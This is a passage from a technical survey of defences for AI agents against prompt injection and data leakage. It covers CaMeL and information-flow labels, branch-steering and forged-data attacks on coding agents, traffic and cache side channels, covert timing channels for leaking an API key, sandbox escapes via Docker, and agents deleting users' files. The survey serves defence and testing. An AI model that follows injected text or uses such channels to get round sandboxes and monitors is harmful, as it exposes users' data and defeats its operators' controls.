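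*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports results for CaMeL with GPT-5.2. The unprotected agent completed 86.5% of AgentDojo's tasks, and CaMeL in its strictest mode completed 36.5%. Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to cover the final answer to the user, which may account for some of the drop. Ordinary injected instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time without a defence, so the benchmark's original attacks are now of little use for measuring how much protection CaMeL adds.

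Peters-Gill and colleagues found a smaller drop on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without security policies, so these drops come from making the model plan without seeing the data that tools return.

### When labels spread too far

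Labels only become more restrictive as an agent combines data. If Sam had not copied Dana on his email, Alice would be the only person allowed to read both the email and the price. After reading both, the agent could not write to Dana about the price, even though she already knew it.

One remedy is to find out which inputs influenced an output. Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies the relevant messages and has the model answer again from those alone, so the answer carries fewer labels. *APPA* (2026) keeps the cautious labels but starts an isolated branch of the agent when it needs one. *APEX* avoids labels altogether, on the grounds that they can get lost or diluted as a model transforms the data. With the cautious method, the output inherits every label from its inputs, which prevents that loss but makes labels spread.

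Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom also worked on FIDES, reply that the usual comparison is unfair because, in practice, an unprotected agent has to ask a person before every consequential action, while an agent with labels has to ask only when a call breaks the policy. They therefore count how many tasks an agent completes without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks without approval, and FIDES completed 50.1%.

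The paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. It builds on FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and policies, so the planner can avoid opening a placeholder unnecessarily. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

That saves effort but makes more depend on a single decision. If the email also contains an attacker's instruction, perhaps in white text, the user may vouch for that instruction too. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people will notice malicious requests, and they leave the design of the approval screen to future work. PRUDENTIA doesn't let users lift secrecy labels in the same way, because whether something is appropriate to share depends on who will receive it.

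### Leaks through the agent's choices

FIDES does not stop an agent from revealing data through its choice among permitted calls. As with a fixed list of web addresses, each choice among N calls can reveal up to log2(N) bits.

Costa and colleagues acknowledge this and defend it as a practical compromise. Closing the gap completely would mean that once the agent had read anything secret, the software would have to block every action with effects an outsider might see. They note that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on Android phones, make the same compromise.

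CaMeL's strict mode does track such indirect influence, but Garby and colleagues found a case that its interpreter misses. Suppose a program sets an answer to "no" and changes it to "yes" if a secret condition holds. When the condition is false, the program skips the change, so the answer keeps its original label even though the "no" reveals that the condition was false. They also found that CaMeL could leak information by retrying after a failure, because secret data can affect whether a policy blocks a call.

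Peters-Gill and colleagues, including CaMeL co-designer Ilia Shumailov, accept the first criticism. Their extension of CaMeL has the same flaw, and they call for a better interpreter. The second criticism doesn't apply to their extension because it never retries.

### Steering an agent down a planned path

The data's effect on which branch runs matters more when a plan has many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to plan ahead for every possible pop-up and missing button. Its plans averaged about 40 conditional branches, compared with four on AgentDojo, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

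An attacker can exploit those branches without giving any instruction. Most plans include a step for dismissing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen detected a cookie notice, the program clicked it as planned, and the browser went to the attacker's site. A CaMeL policy can't easily prevent this, because a click on a point on the screen might do anything.

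*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested agents against 74 attacks. 90.5% succeeded against an ordinary agent and 87.8% against the CaMeL version, so separating the planner from the screen gave almost no protection against branch steering. The paper's own system, COBRA, reduced the rate to zero by fixing in advance which parameters and destinations each branch may use.

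### Labels that get lost between agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One queried a database, one sent messages, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address as well.

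The first two agents correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. But the coordinator included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. The messaging agent's planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outside address.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by splitting each request into an instruction and data. The receiving planner sees only the instruction, which is not allowed to contain anything that came from a tool. The data travels separately, with its labels. On a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the split requests. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any of these protections.

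### False data without instructions

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described attacks that contain no instructions. Tools usually return data in a structured format, where quotation marks and brackets separate fields such as an email's sender and its text. The attacker writes an email whose text imitates this format, so that it seems to end one message and begin another from a trusted colleague. Ordinary software would still read it as a single email because it follows the format exactly, but a language model interprets the format loosely and may accept the second message as real, even when the imitation uses the wrong punctuation.

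The method worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A GitHub comment that appeared to come from a project's maintainer got all three to run malicious commands. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

Choi and colleagues then ran 108 such attacks on AgentDojo with GPT-5.2.

| Defence | Data-only attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Classifier that looks for injected instructions | 50.0% |
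| Plan then execute | 40.7% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL without policies | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with its normal policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | 22.2% |
| CaMeL in strict mode | 0% |

Classifiers and fixed plans help little because the agent is still doing what the user asked, only with false data. CaMeL's planner never saw the forged text, but the second model read it and extracted the wrong values. The normal policies should have caught more of these cases, but a bug removed the untrusted label when the second model extracted a value, so the 23.1% reflects the software more than the design. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers.

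The papers that proposed these designs had already acknowledged this weakness. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues write that an attacker's calendar entry could change the text of an email the user had asked for. Costa and colleagues note that a malicious email could make the second model return an empty summary. They suggest that a policy could require trusted values as well as a trusted plan, but this would also block legitimate summaries of external email.

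Secrecy labels can still prevent theft in these cases. If a forged message makes the agent send a contract to the wrong address, the software can compare that address with the contract's permitted readers and refuse to send it. The list of readers has to come from the mail or file system's records, because a model that extracted it from the text could be fooled by the same forgery. Secrecy labels don't help when false data corrupts the task itself, as when a fake transaction changes the total a user asked the agent to calculate.

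## Timing, traffic size and other side channels

Allowlists, permissions and secrecy labels all check what an application tries to do, but they don't hide the size of a permitted reply or how long it takes, and an outsider can learn something from either. OWASP still recommends limiting what an application can reach as a defense against side-channel attacks. This works against one attack OWASP describes, but not against most of what researchers call side channels.

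### Theft of the model

The attack that limits on reach do stop is OWASP's scenario in which information about the model goes to a machine the attacker controls.

Even an imperfect limit protects model weights fairly well, because they are large. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so sending it through name lookups at 45 bytes per lookup would take more than 300 million lookups. The basic facts of its architecture, however, are only a few numbers and would fit into one lookup. An application that uses a provider's model over the internet cannot leak the weights this way, because they stay on the provider's machines.

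An attacker can also steal part of a model without making the application contact anyone. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to OpenAI's ada and babbage models using ordinary API access, as described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last step in these models multiplies a list of internal numbers by a table of weights, the projection matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much longer than the internal list, so the scores from many prompts share a pattern. An attacker can use this pattern to work out the length of the list and then the matrix, except for differences that don't affect the scores. Recovering both models' matrices cost less than $20 and confirmed that their lists had 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering gpt-3.5-turbo's matrix would cost under $2,000.

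Limits on the application's connections don't prevent this attack, because the attacker gets the information from the model's answers. Nor do they stop a competitor from training a new model on those answers. OWASP cites the paper, and two of OWASP's other recommendations do address such attacks: revealing fewer of the model's scores and limiting how many requests each customer can make.

### Reading encrypted replies

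Chat services usually send an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its length. Anyone who can record the traffic, such as an internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network, gets a series of sizes and arrival times.

In *What Was Your Prompt?*, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024) used message sizes to guess the text of AI assistants' responses. Many assistants at the time sent one token per message, so the traffic revealed the length of nearly every word. Many sentences fit any given series of lengths, so the researchers trained language models on an assistant's typical answers to find the most likely one. They report accurately reconstructing 29% of responses and inferring the topic of 55%.

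Those figures cover only the first segment of each answer, roughly a sentence, in a test with exact token lengths. For whole answers, 38% of the reconstructions met the looser standard and about 5% met the stricter one. The looser standard is generous enough that a guess that certain foods help with weight loss and inflammation passed when the real sentence was about mental focus and productivity. On recorded traffic, success on first segments ranged from 18% to 53%. The lowest rate was for OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs.

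In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), whom Schneier quotes on money laundering, tried the easier task of recognising a topic. They asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each version up to 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models, on a scale where 100% means perfect separation of the two kinds of question.

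Schneier's figure, 5% to 20% of conversations about money laundering found with no false alarms, is McDonald and Bar Or's projection for 17 models. It assumes 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on that topic. The projection rests on little data, since their precision figures imply a test set of about 2,340 unrelated conversations. A single false alarm in that set would be a rate of about four in 10,000. At that rate, if an observer found a tenth of the target conversations, only about 2% of the conversations they flagged would be about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

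### Padding, batching and their limits

Since the observer is watching a permitted connection, the service has to change the traffic itself.

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defenses on GPT-4o mini, which was harder to protect than most models. Adding random text to each piece of the response lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%, although groups of that size removed most of the risk for the majority of the other models they tested. Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

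After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied.

Existing defences may not be enough against a better attack. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chat application and found only one with full defences. In tests on medical and legital applications, its attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's prompts. The attacker first uses the same application to collect sample conversations and the traffic they produce. A language model then writes text that resembles the closest samples and fits the victim's traffic. The method presumably works best where conversations are similar, as with a medical questionnaire.

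Zhang and colleagues note that most application developers can't add padding themselves, because that requires changing how the provider streams replies. A developer can instead deliver each answer whole, which Weiss and colleagues also suggest. The user then waits longer to see anything, and an observer can still estimate the answer's total length and measure how long it took.

### What an agent's traffic reveals

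An agent's traffic can reveal what it is working on, even when the traffic is encrypted. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of two to five agents doing ten kinds of task, from fixing bugs to analysing contracts. A classifier identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic between the agents and the model with about 86% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. With traffic from only a single agent, accuracy was 66.5% to 78%.

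Without any information about sizes, the classifier was still 54% to 59% accurate, so padding alone would not hide the task. Accuracy would probably be lower on the open internet, because the classifier had to choose among only ten known kinds of task and every agent used the same small model on a local server. Such an attack also requires a recording point on the network path and trained classifiers for each agent and provider, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

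Limiting which hosts an agent can reach helps against one kind of traffic analysis. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that research agents visit 70 to 140 domains. Using only the addresses and timing of these visits, they recovered over 73% of what they call the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. An agent confined to a few hosts would produce less distinctive traffic, though it could hardly do open research. If the agent instead read stored copies of pages, as in OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an outside observer couldn't use the addresses it contacted to tell which sites it was reading.

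### Caches shared between users

An attacker who shares a cache with other users can test guesses about their prompts by timing the replies. A guess has to match from the first token, because the service reuses cached work only for prompts that begin the same way.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. To detect caching, they compared the second account's response times with those for entirely new prompts. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers. At least five made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the results.

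The timing also revealed part of a model's architecture, which is close to the theft OWASP describes. Using only permitted requests, Gu and colleagues found that OpenAI's embedding model, which converts text into lists of numbers, reused cached work even when the end of the prompt had changed. This is possible only if the model processes each token without regard to later ones, so they concluded that it was a decoder-only transformer, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

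Extracting an unknown prompt is much harder than confirming a guess. Gu and colleagues couldn't do it token by token, because one wrong token spoils every later guess and testing a guess puts it into the cache. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* reported token-by-token extraction in a simulation, but Gu and colleagues point out that it took more than 200 measurements per token on average and that the simulation had no network delays. A known form with a few private details filled in would be an easier target.

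Giving each user a separate cache prevents this leak, but a gateway can reintroduce it. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenRouter, a service that forwards its customers' requests to many model providers under its own account. Customers who contacted OpenAI, Groq or Fireworks directly did not share a cache with each other. Customers who went through OpenRouter shared one at all three, because each provider treated them as one organisation. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of the test requests matched another customer's cached prompt. Groq's replies included the number of tokens that came from the cache, so an attacker there would not need to measure response times.

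The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own provider keys. A company that uses a gateway or credential vault to add one shared key to everyone's model requests could create the same leak among its staff.

Separate caches also make a service slower. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) found that separating caches lengthened the median wait for the first token by roughly 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. Their own system keeps the shared cache but watches for someone trying many different continuations of the same sensitive text, then delays the replies so that a cached prompt seems like a new one. This cut the success of three known attacks nearly to the level of guessing. The first few attempts still get undelayed replies, which might be enough for an attacker who only has to choose among three possible diagnoses in a known form.

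### Signalling without a network

An attacker who has hijacked an agent can create further channels, even if the agent runs in a sandbox with no network. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this difficulty using the example of a customer who gives confidential data to a service program. The customer wants to be sure that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking messages isn't enough, because the program could save the data in a file that the owner reads later, or encode it in the amount of the bill, which the owner has to see.

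Permission to read a file can be enough to send secret data, without writing any of it into a file. Suppose the system doesn't let one program write to a file while another is reading it. The service program holds the file open to send a 1 and closes it to send a 0. The owner's program reads each bit by trying to open the file for writing, and gets an error if the service program has it open. The programs use two more files in the same way to signal when each is ready for the next bit.

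A program can also send a message by switching between heavy calculation and disk access, which changes the speed of other programs on the same machine. Lampson points out that a suitable code can get the message through however small this effect is, though perhaps very slowly. A hijacked agent could similarly leak data through a shared project folder, its token bill or the load on a rented server.

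Lampson's full solution lets the customer determine everything about the program that its owner can observe. For example, the customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the operating system might slow the program down or add unnecessary disk accesses to make its load match a set pattern. This can use a lot of computing resources, so Lampson also suggests accepting some leakage and limiting how much each channel can carry.

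### Removing the observer or lowering the rate

All these channels require someone who can observe the agent. An agent that runs on its own machine and shares no files or services with anything the attacker can observe has nobody to signal to. Limits on reach help by cutting the agent off from shared folders and internal services, but a network allowlist alone doesn't stop it from signaling through a disk or processor it shares with other programs.

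A useful agent still has to send something to somebody. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, notes that it can always leak one bit by sending a message or not sending it. The timing of the message can carry more. Suppose an agent posts one message an hour and an outsider can see the exact second it appears. The agent can choose among 3,600 moments, so each message carries

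log2(3,600) = 11.8 bits

The timing of 21 messages with the same text is enough to leak the 238-bit API key from the earlier example in less than a day. If a gateway holds the messages and releases them only on the hour, the outsider learns only whether a message appeared. That limits the leak to one bit an hour, so the key takes about ten days.

*AgenticOS* (2026) recommends fixed time windows like these, along with output in standard-size blocks and fixed templates for sensitive material. Random delays only lower the leak rate, according to Metere, while sending at a constant rate closes the timing channel. To keep the rate constant, the gateway has to send a dummy message whenever the agent has nothing to send. This works against someone who sees only encrypted traffic, but not against a recipient who can tell the dummies from real messages.

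A slow channel, like a capped number of web requests, can still do serious harm if the secret is small. Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a single bit can reveal whether someone is likely to default on a loan. Limiting capacity prevents such a leak only if the channel carries less information than the most damaging fact contains, the sender can't pick out that fact, or the sender and receiver have no shared understanding about what to send. The argument is theoretical, but an attacker using prompt injection can easily get around the last two conditions, because the planted text can specify which fact to send and how to encode it.

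The table below assumes that the limits on reach cover name lookups and internal services as well as outside hosts.

| Channel | Effect of limits on reach | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model information sent to an attacker's server | Stopped | Keeping weights where the application can't read them |
| Name lookups | Stopped | Regular tests with a domain the operator owns |
| Shared files and file locks | Stopped if the attacker can't observe the same storage | Separate storage for each task |
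| Sites a research agent visits | Slowed | Reading stored copies of pages |
| Timing of permitted messages | Slowed; stopped if no outsider can observe them | Fixed schedules and standard sizes |
| Amount of the bill | Untouched | Bills with little detail |
| Load on a shared machine | Untouched | A separate machine |
| Size and timing of streamed replies | Untouched | Padding, batching, or sending answers whole |
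| Prompt caches shared between users | Untouched | Separate caches or delayed replies |
| Model extraction through ordinary queries | Untouched | Revealing fewer scores; limits on requests |

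## Complete configurations in products and what they cost

Few people who use an assistant will write an allowlist or a Content Security Policy. They get the combination of controls the vendor built in, and the vendor has to decide how much usefulness to give up for security.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's strictest configuration for ChatGPT is an optional setting called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the company offered it to organisations from February and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users and intends it for people who handle sensitive data and are likely targets, such as executives and security teams.

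OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists the restrictions as they stood in early December 2026. ChatGPT can read web pages only from stored copies, so its browsing sends no request to the live site. Deep research and agent mode don't work. ChatGPT can't show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web, though users can still upload pictures and generate new ones. It can't download files to analyse, but it can work on files the user uploads. Users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.

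Willison approves of the design because ordinary software applies these limits, rather than an AI system that an attacker could manipulate. Willison also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker, which seems fair because OpenAI would otherwise have little reason to offer a mode that removes so much functionality.

Lockdown Mode handles apps, which connect ChatGPT to services such as mail and file storage, differently depending on the account. On personal and small self-service business accounts, it blocks live access to outside services, and actions that write to them, where these conflict with its protections. In workspaces managed by an organisation, it doesn't turn apps off automatically. The administrator chooses which apps and actions remain, because some organisations depend on them, so an employee in Lockdown Mode may still have an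 app that can post where outsiders can read.

OpenAI gives these administrators a risk ranking:

| Risk | App actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reading or writing through an untrusted app | The app's maker may be the attacker |
| High | Writing through a trusted app when the administrator can't confirm who will see the result | An attacker may be able to see it |
| Medium | Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | The action still has side effects |
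| Medium | Reading through a trusted app | It can supply data for an attacker to steal by another route |
| Medium | Searching an index that the administrator manages | It makes fewer outside requests but can still expose sensitive data |

No action ranks as low risk.

Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, and it leaves ChatGPT's memory on. Users can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. If ChatGPT remembers facts from protected chats, an attacker might be able to steal them from an unprotected chat.

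OpenAI warns that data may still leak through apps that stay switched on, features that combine in unexpected ways, or methods that attackers discover later. *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an example found by the security company Check Point. ChatGPT can preview a web page inside a conversation, in an isolated frame that shouldn't contact outside hosts without the user's consent. Check Point found that the page could open a new window outside that isolation, which in the desktop application let an attacker steal chat data without a click from the user. OpenAI fixed the flaw on September 18, 2026.

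Turning off browsing and agent mode could not have prevented that leak, because the request came from the software that displays the conversation.

### What coding agents can reach by default

The table compares the network settings that apply to shell commands in Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers. It shows the settings as documented between June and October 2026 in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and *Agent internet access*, and in Anthropic's and GitHub's documentation.

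| Agent | Default access | Who may widen it | Where the limit applies | Name lookups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | None | The user, by approving a command or changing a setting | Operating system, plus an optional proxy | With the proxy, a "best-effort" check that the name leads to a public address |
| Codex in the cloud | None once set-up has finished | Whoever configures the environment | OpenAI's containers | Not described |
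| Claude Code | The user's own access, because the sandbox is off; no hosts once it is on | The user, or a second model in auto mode; administrators can lock the list | Operating system, plus a proxy outside the sandbox | Only the proxy can look up names; it refuses those that lead only to local addresses |
| Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, package registries and similar hosts | Repository administrators, unless the organisation forbids it | A firewall around commands run through the Bash tool | Not described |

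Codex starts with the least access, but a user can easily give it too much. One setting turns on network access for commands, and another turns on the proxy that enforces a list of domains. A user who changes only the first gives every command unrestricted network access. The cloud version offers a preset list of about 70 domains, which saves users the "trial and error" of finding the right ones. The list includes github.com and google.com, and if its entries also cover subdomains, the google.com entry allows access to Google Forms.

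The cloud version protects credentials well. OpenAI makes stored secrets available only while set-up scripts run and removes them before the agent starts, so a hijacked agent has no copy to steal.

Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed hosts, but commands can still run outside the sandbox. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, normally after asking the user. But a rule that already permits the command also permits the retry, so a user who once allowed a download tool may never be asked. Anthropic lets organisations turn off both the fallback and the retry.

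Copilot's firewall is on by default. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes a change in April that let organisations lock the settings for all their repositories, though by default the settings are still managed separately for each repository. Allowing a domain always allows its subdomains too, but administrators can instead allow a single path on one host. The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or set-up steps, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get past it.

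### One assistant before and after

Suppose a software company runs an assistant for its support team. The assistant reads customers' bug reports, searches the web for the error messages, runs code to reproduce the fault, and opens an issue in the company's tracker. Anyone can email the support address, so an attacker can send text to the model at any time.

| Part | Reach before | Reach after |
|---|---|---|
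| Mail | Read, send and delete in every mailbox | Read the support mailbox |
| Web | Open any live address | Search, and read stored copies of pages |
| Code | Any host, any name lookup, the internal network and the metadata service | Downloads from one package registry, through a gateway |
| Issue tracker | Write to every project, public or private | Create issues in one private project without outside members |
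| Displayed text | Any image or link | No outside images; links only to the tracker |

The mail and tracker tools run outside the code sandbox and get their keys from a vault. The sandbox has no keys and no connection to the tracker. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* similarly advises developers who build their own agents to run the code on isolated machines, permit traffic only to approved endpoints, and separate users who must not share data.

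If the code later has to sign in somewhere, the proxy can supply the key. Claude Code has an option that gives the program only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. The operator should name the hosts that may receive the key. Otherwise, Anthropic notes, the proxy will substitute it in requests to every permitted host.

Each of these documented attacks would have worked against the original assistant. The right-hand column gives a mistake that would let it work again.

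| Attack | Rule that stops it | Mistake that would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered image | The application strips outside images from answers and issues | Cleaning the answers but not the issues |
| Name lookup | The sandbox can't send lookups, and the gateway resolves only the registry's name | Pointing the sandbox at an ordinary resolver |
| Upload to a permitted API | The gateway permits only downloads, from a host the attacker can't monitor | Adding a file-storing API that accepts anyone's key |
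| Letter-by-letter links | The web tool reads stored copies, so the attacker's site receives no request | Fetching a page live when the store lacks a copy |
| Metadata request | The sandbox and the web tool refuse the address, and the machine has no cloud credentials | Adding a tool outside the sandbox that opens any address |

The tool has to remove images from an issue before creating it, because a colleague will open the issue in a browser, which may load any image it contains. The company's Content Security Policy doesn't apply on the tracker's pages, so it can't block those images.

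A hijacked assistant can still copy a confidential email into an issue that the whole development team can read. It can also put a customer's name into a search query, which the search company receives. A coding agent that later works through the issues will also read the attacker's text, and it may have much wider network access than the support assistant.

The support team loses some convenience. Staff have to send their own replies, and the assistant can't open a page that nobody has stored. If the company keeps its bugs in a public tracker, somebody has to read and approve the exact text of each issue before it appears.

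### Testing with a planted marker

An operator can test the configuration by planting a marker, a unique random string, in private data and trying to get it out. For the support assistant, the marker could go in a fake customer email. Sixteen random lower-case letters and digits are enough. They are very unlikely to appear together by chance, fit into one part of a host name, and lose no information in a name lookup, which ignores capitals.

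To see what an attacker would see, the operator also needs a web server, a domain whose lookup logs the operator can read, and an outsider's account on any permitted service that stores data.

The operator should first test the rules without the model, because the model might refuse to make the attempts, and a refusal would look like a working rule. The operator runs commands in the sandbox that try to send the marker in a web request, in a name lookup, and in an upload with an outsider's key. Another command requests credentials from the metadata address, and any answer means the rule has failed. To test the display, the operator gives the application a prepared answer whose image address contains the marker, then does the same with an issue. To test the web tool, the operator asks it for a new page on the test server and checks that no request arrives.

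The operator can then find forgotten routes by running the whole assistant with test instructions planted in an email. Using a different marker for each route shows which one leaked. No legitimate traffic should reach the test server, so the operator should investigate every request there, even if the marker is missing, because the model may have encoded it or split it up.

An empty log could also mean that the test is broken. To rule this out, the operator repeats each attempt in a copy of the system that has the relevant rule turned off and contains only fake data, and confirms that the marker arrives.

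Some vendors make it easier to test these restrictions. OpenAI supplies a command that runs any program inside Codex's sandbox. Anthropic lists commands for checking Claude Code's sandbox and warns that Claude has to run them, because commands that users type usually run outside the sandbox. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, so a test request to a blocked address should produce a warning.

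### Blocked work and stale results

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI says search results may also be limited, unavailable or stale. An old copy of a programming manual is usually good enough, but a security bulletin even a day old may lack a fix released this morning.

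For coding agents, much of the inconvenience of sandboxing comes from tools that don't work inside the sandbox. Docker doesn't run in Claude Code's sandbox, and on macOS neither does git over SSH, so users may exclude them from it. Excluding Docker is risky because it takes its instructions from a project file that Claude can write. A hijacked agent can write that file and then run Docker outside the sandbox, regaining most of the access the sandbox had blocked.

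The best measurements of blocked work come from research systems such as ClawGuard, which cost agents most on web tasks, rather than from products.

### Approval fatigue

Asking the user for approval is the usual compromise between blocking an action and allowing it. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, where people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving.

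Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often, so awareness alone evidently doesn't prevent it. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the figure may not hold for developers in general. But it is a poor sign for any control that depends on careful approval, since it comes from developers who reviewed code carefully.

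*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that people may approve requests repeatedly out of habit or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. If so, software shouldn't stop asking for approval just because a user has approved many earlier requests.

A sandbox can reduce the number of approval prompts users see because commands inside it are less dangerous. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code when sandboxed commands run automatically, but notes that this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. Claude Code and Codex can also send some approval requests to a second model instead of the user, though an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

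Asking users for approval less often doesn't help if the software stops asking about dangerous actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated sessions of ten tasks in which each approval request made the user more likely to approve the next. When the software asked only about payment amounts and new recipients, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions. Most of these attacks, accounting for 25 of the 31 percentage points, used actions that no longer needed approval. That pattern matters more than the exact numbers, because the rate of fatigue was an assumption.

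In another scenario, the attacker split a payment into small pieces that needed no approval. The attack always worked when the policy had no limit on the total and never worked when it had one. Ordinary work needed few interruptions in these tests, averaging 0.75 prompts per task on AgentDojo.

### Harm that needs no exit

A hijacked or mistaken agent can do damage without sending anything out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80 of them, the agent acted with automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of approval prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the action's effect clear. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

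Limits on file access help with this where network limits can't. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project folder and a few others, which leaves the project exposed. Codex by default also makes the project's version history read-only, so an agent that deletes the working files can't delete the committed copies, though uncommitted work can still be lost. For tools outside the sandbox, Codex always asks before a call that the tool's maker has labelled destructive, but this safeguard doesn't cover destructive calls that the maker forgot to label.

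Lockdown Mode also does not stop a malicious instruction in an uploaded file from making ChatGPT give a wrong answer, because this requires no network access. An attacker could change the account number in an invoice summary so that the user pays the wrong account. The assistant could also tell the user to paste a password into the attacker's website, and no control on the application would prevent the user from doing so.

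A coding agent with no network access can cause a similar delayed leak by adding code to the project that sends data out when it runs. The code is harmless in the sandbox, but a developer may later run it on a machine with network access. The main protection is to review the agent's code before it leaves the sandbox, and the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey seem to take more care over that than over approvals.
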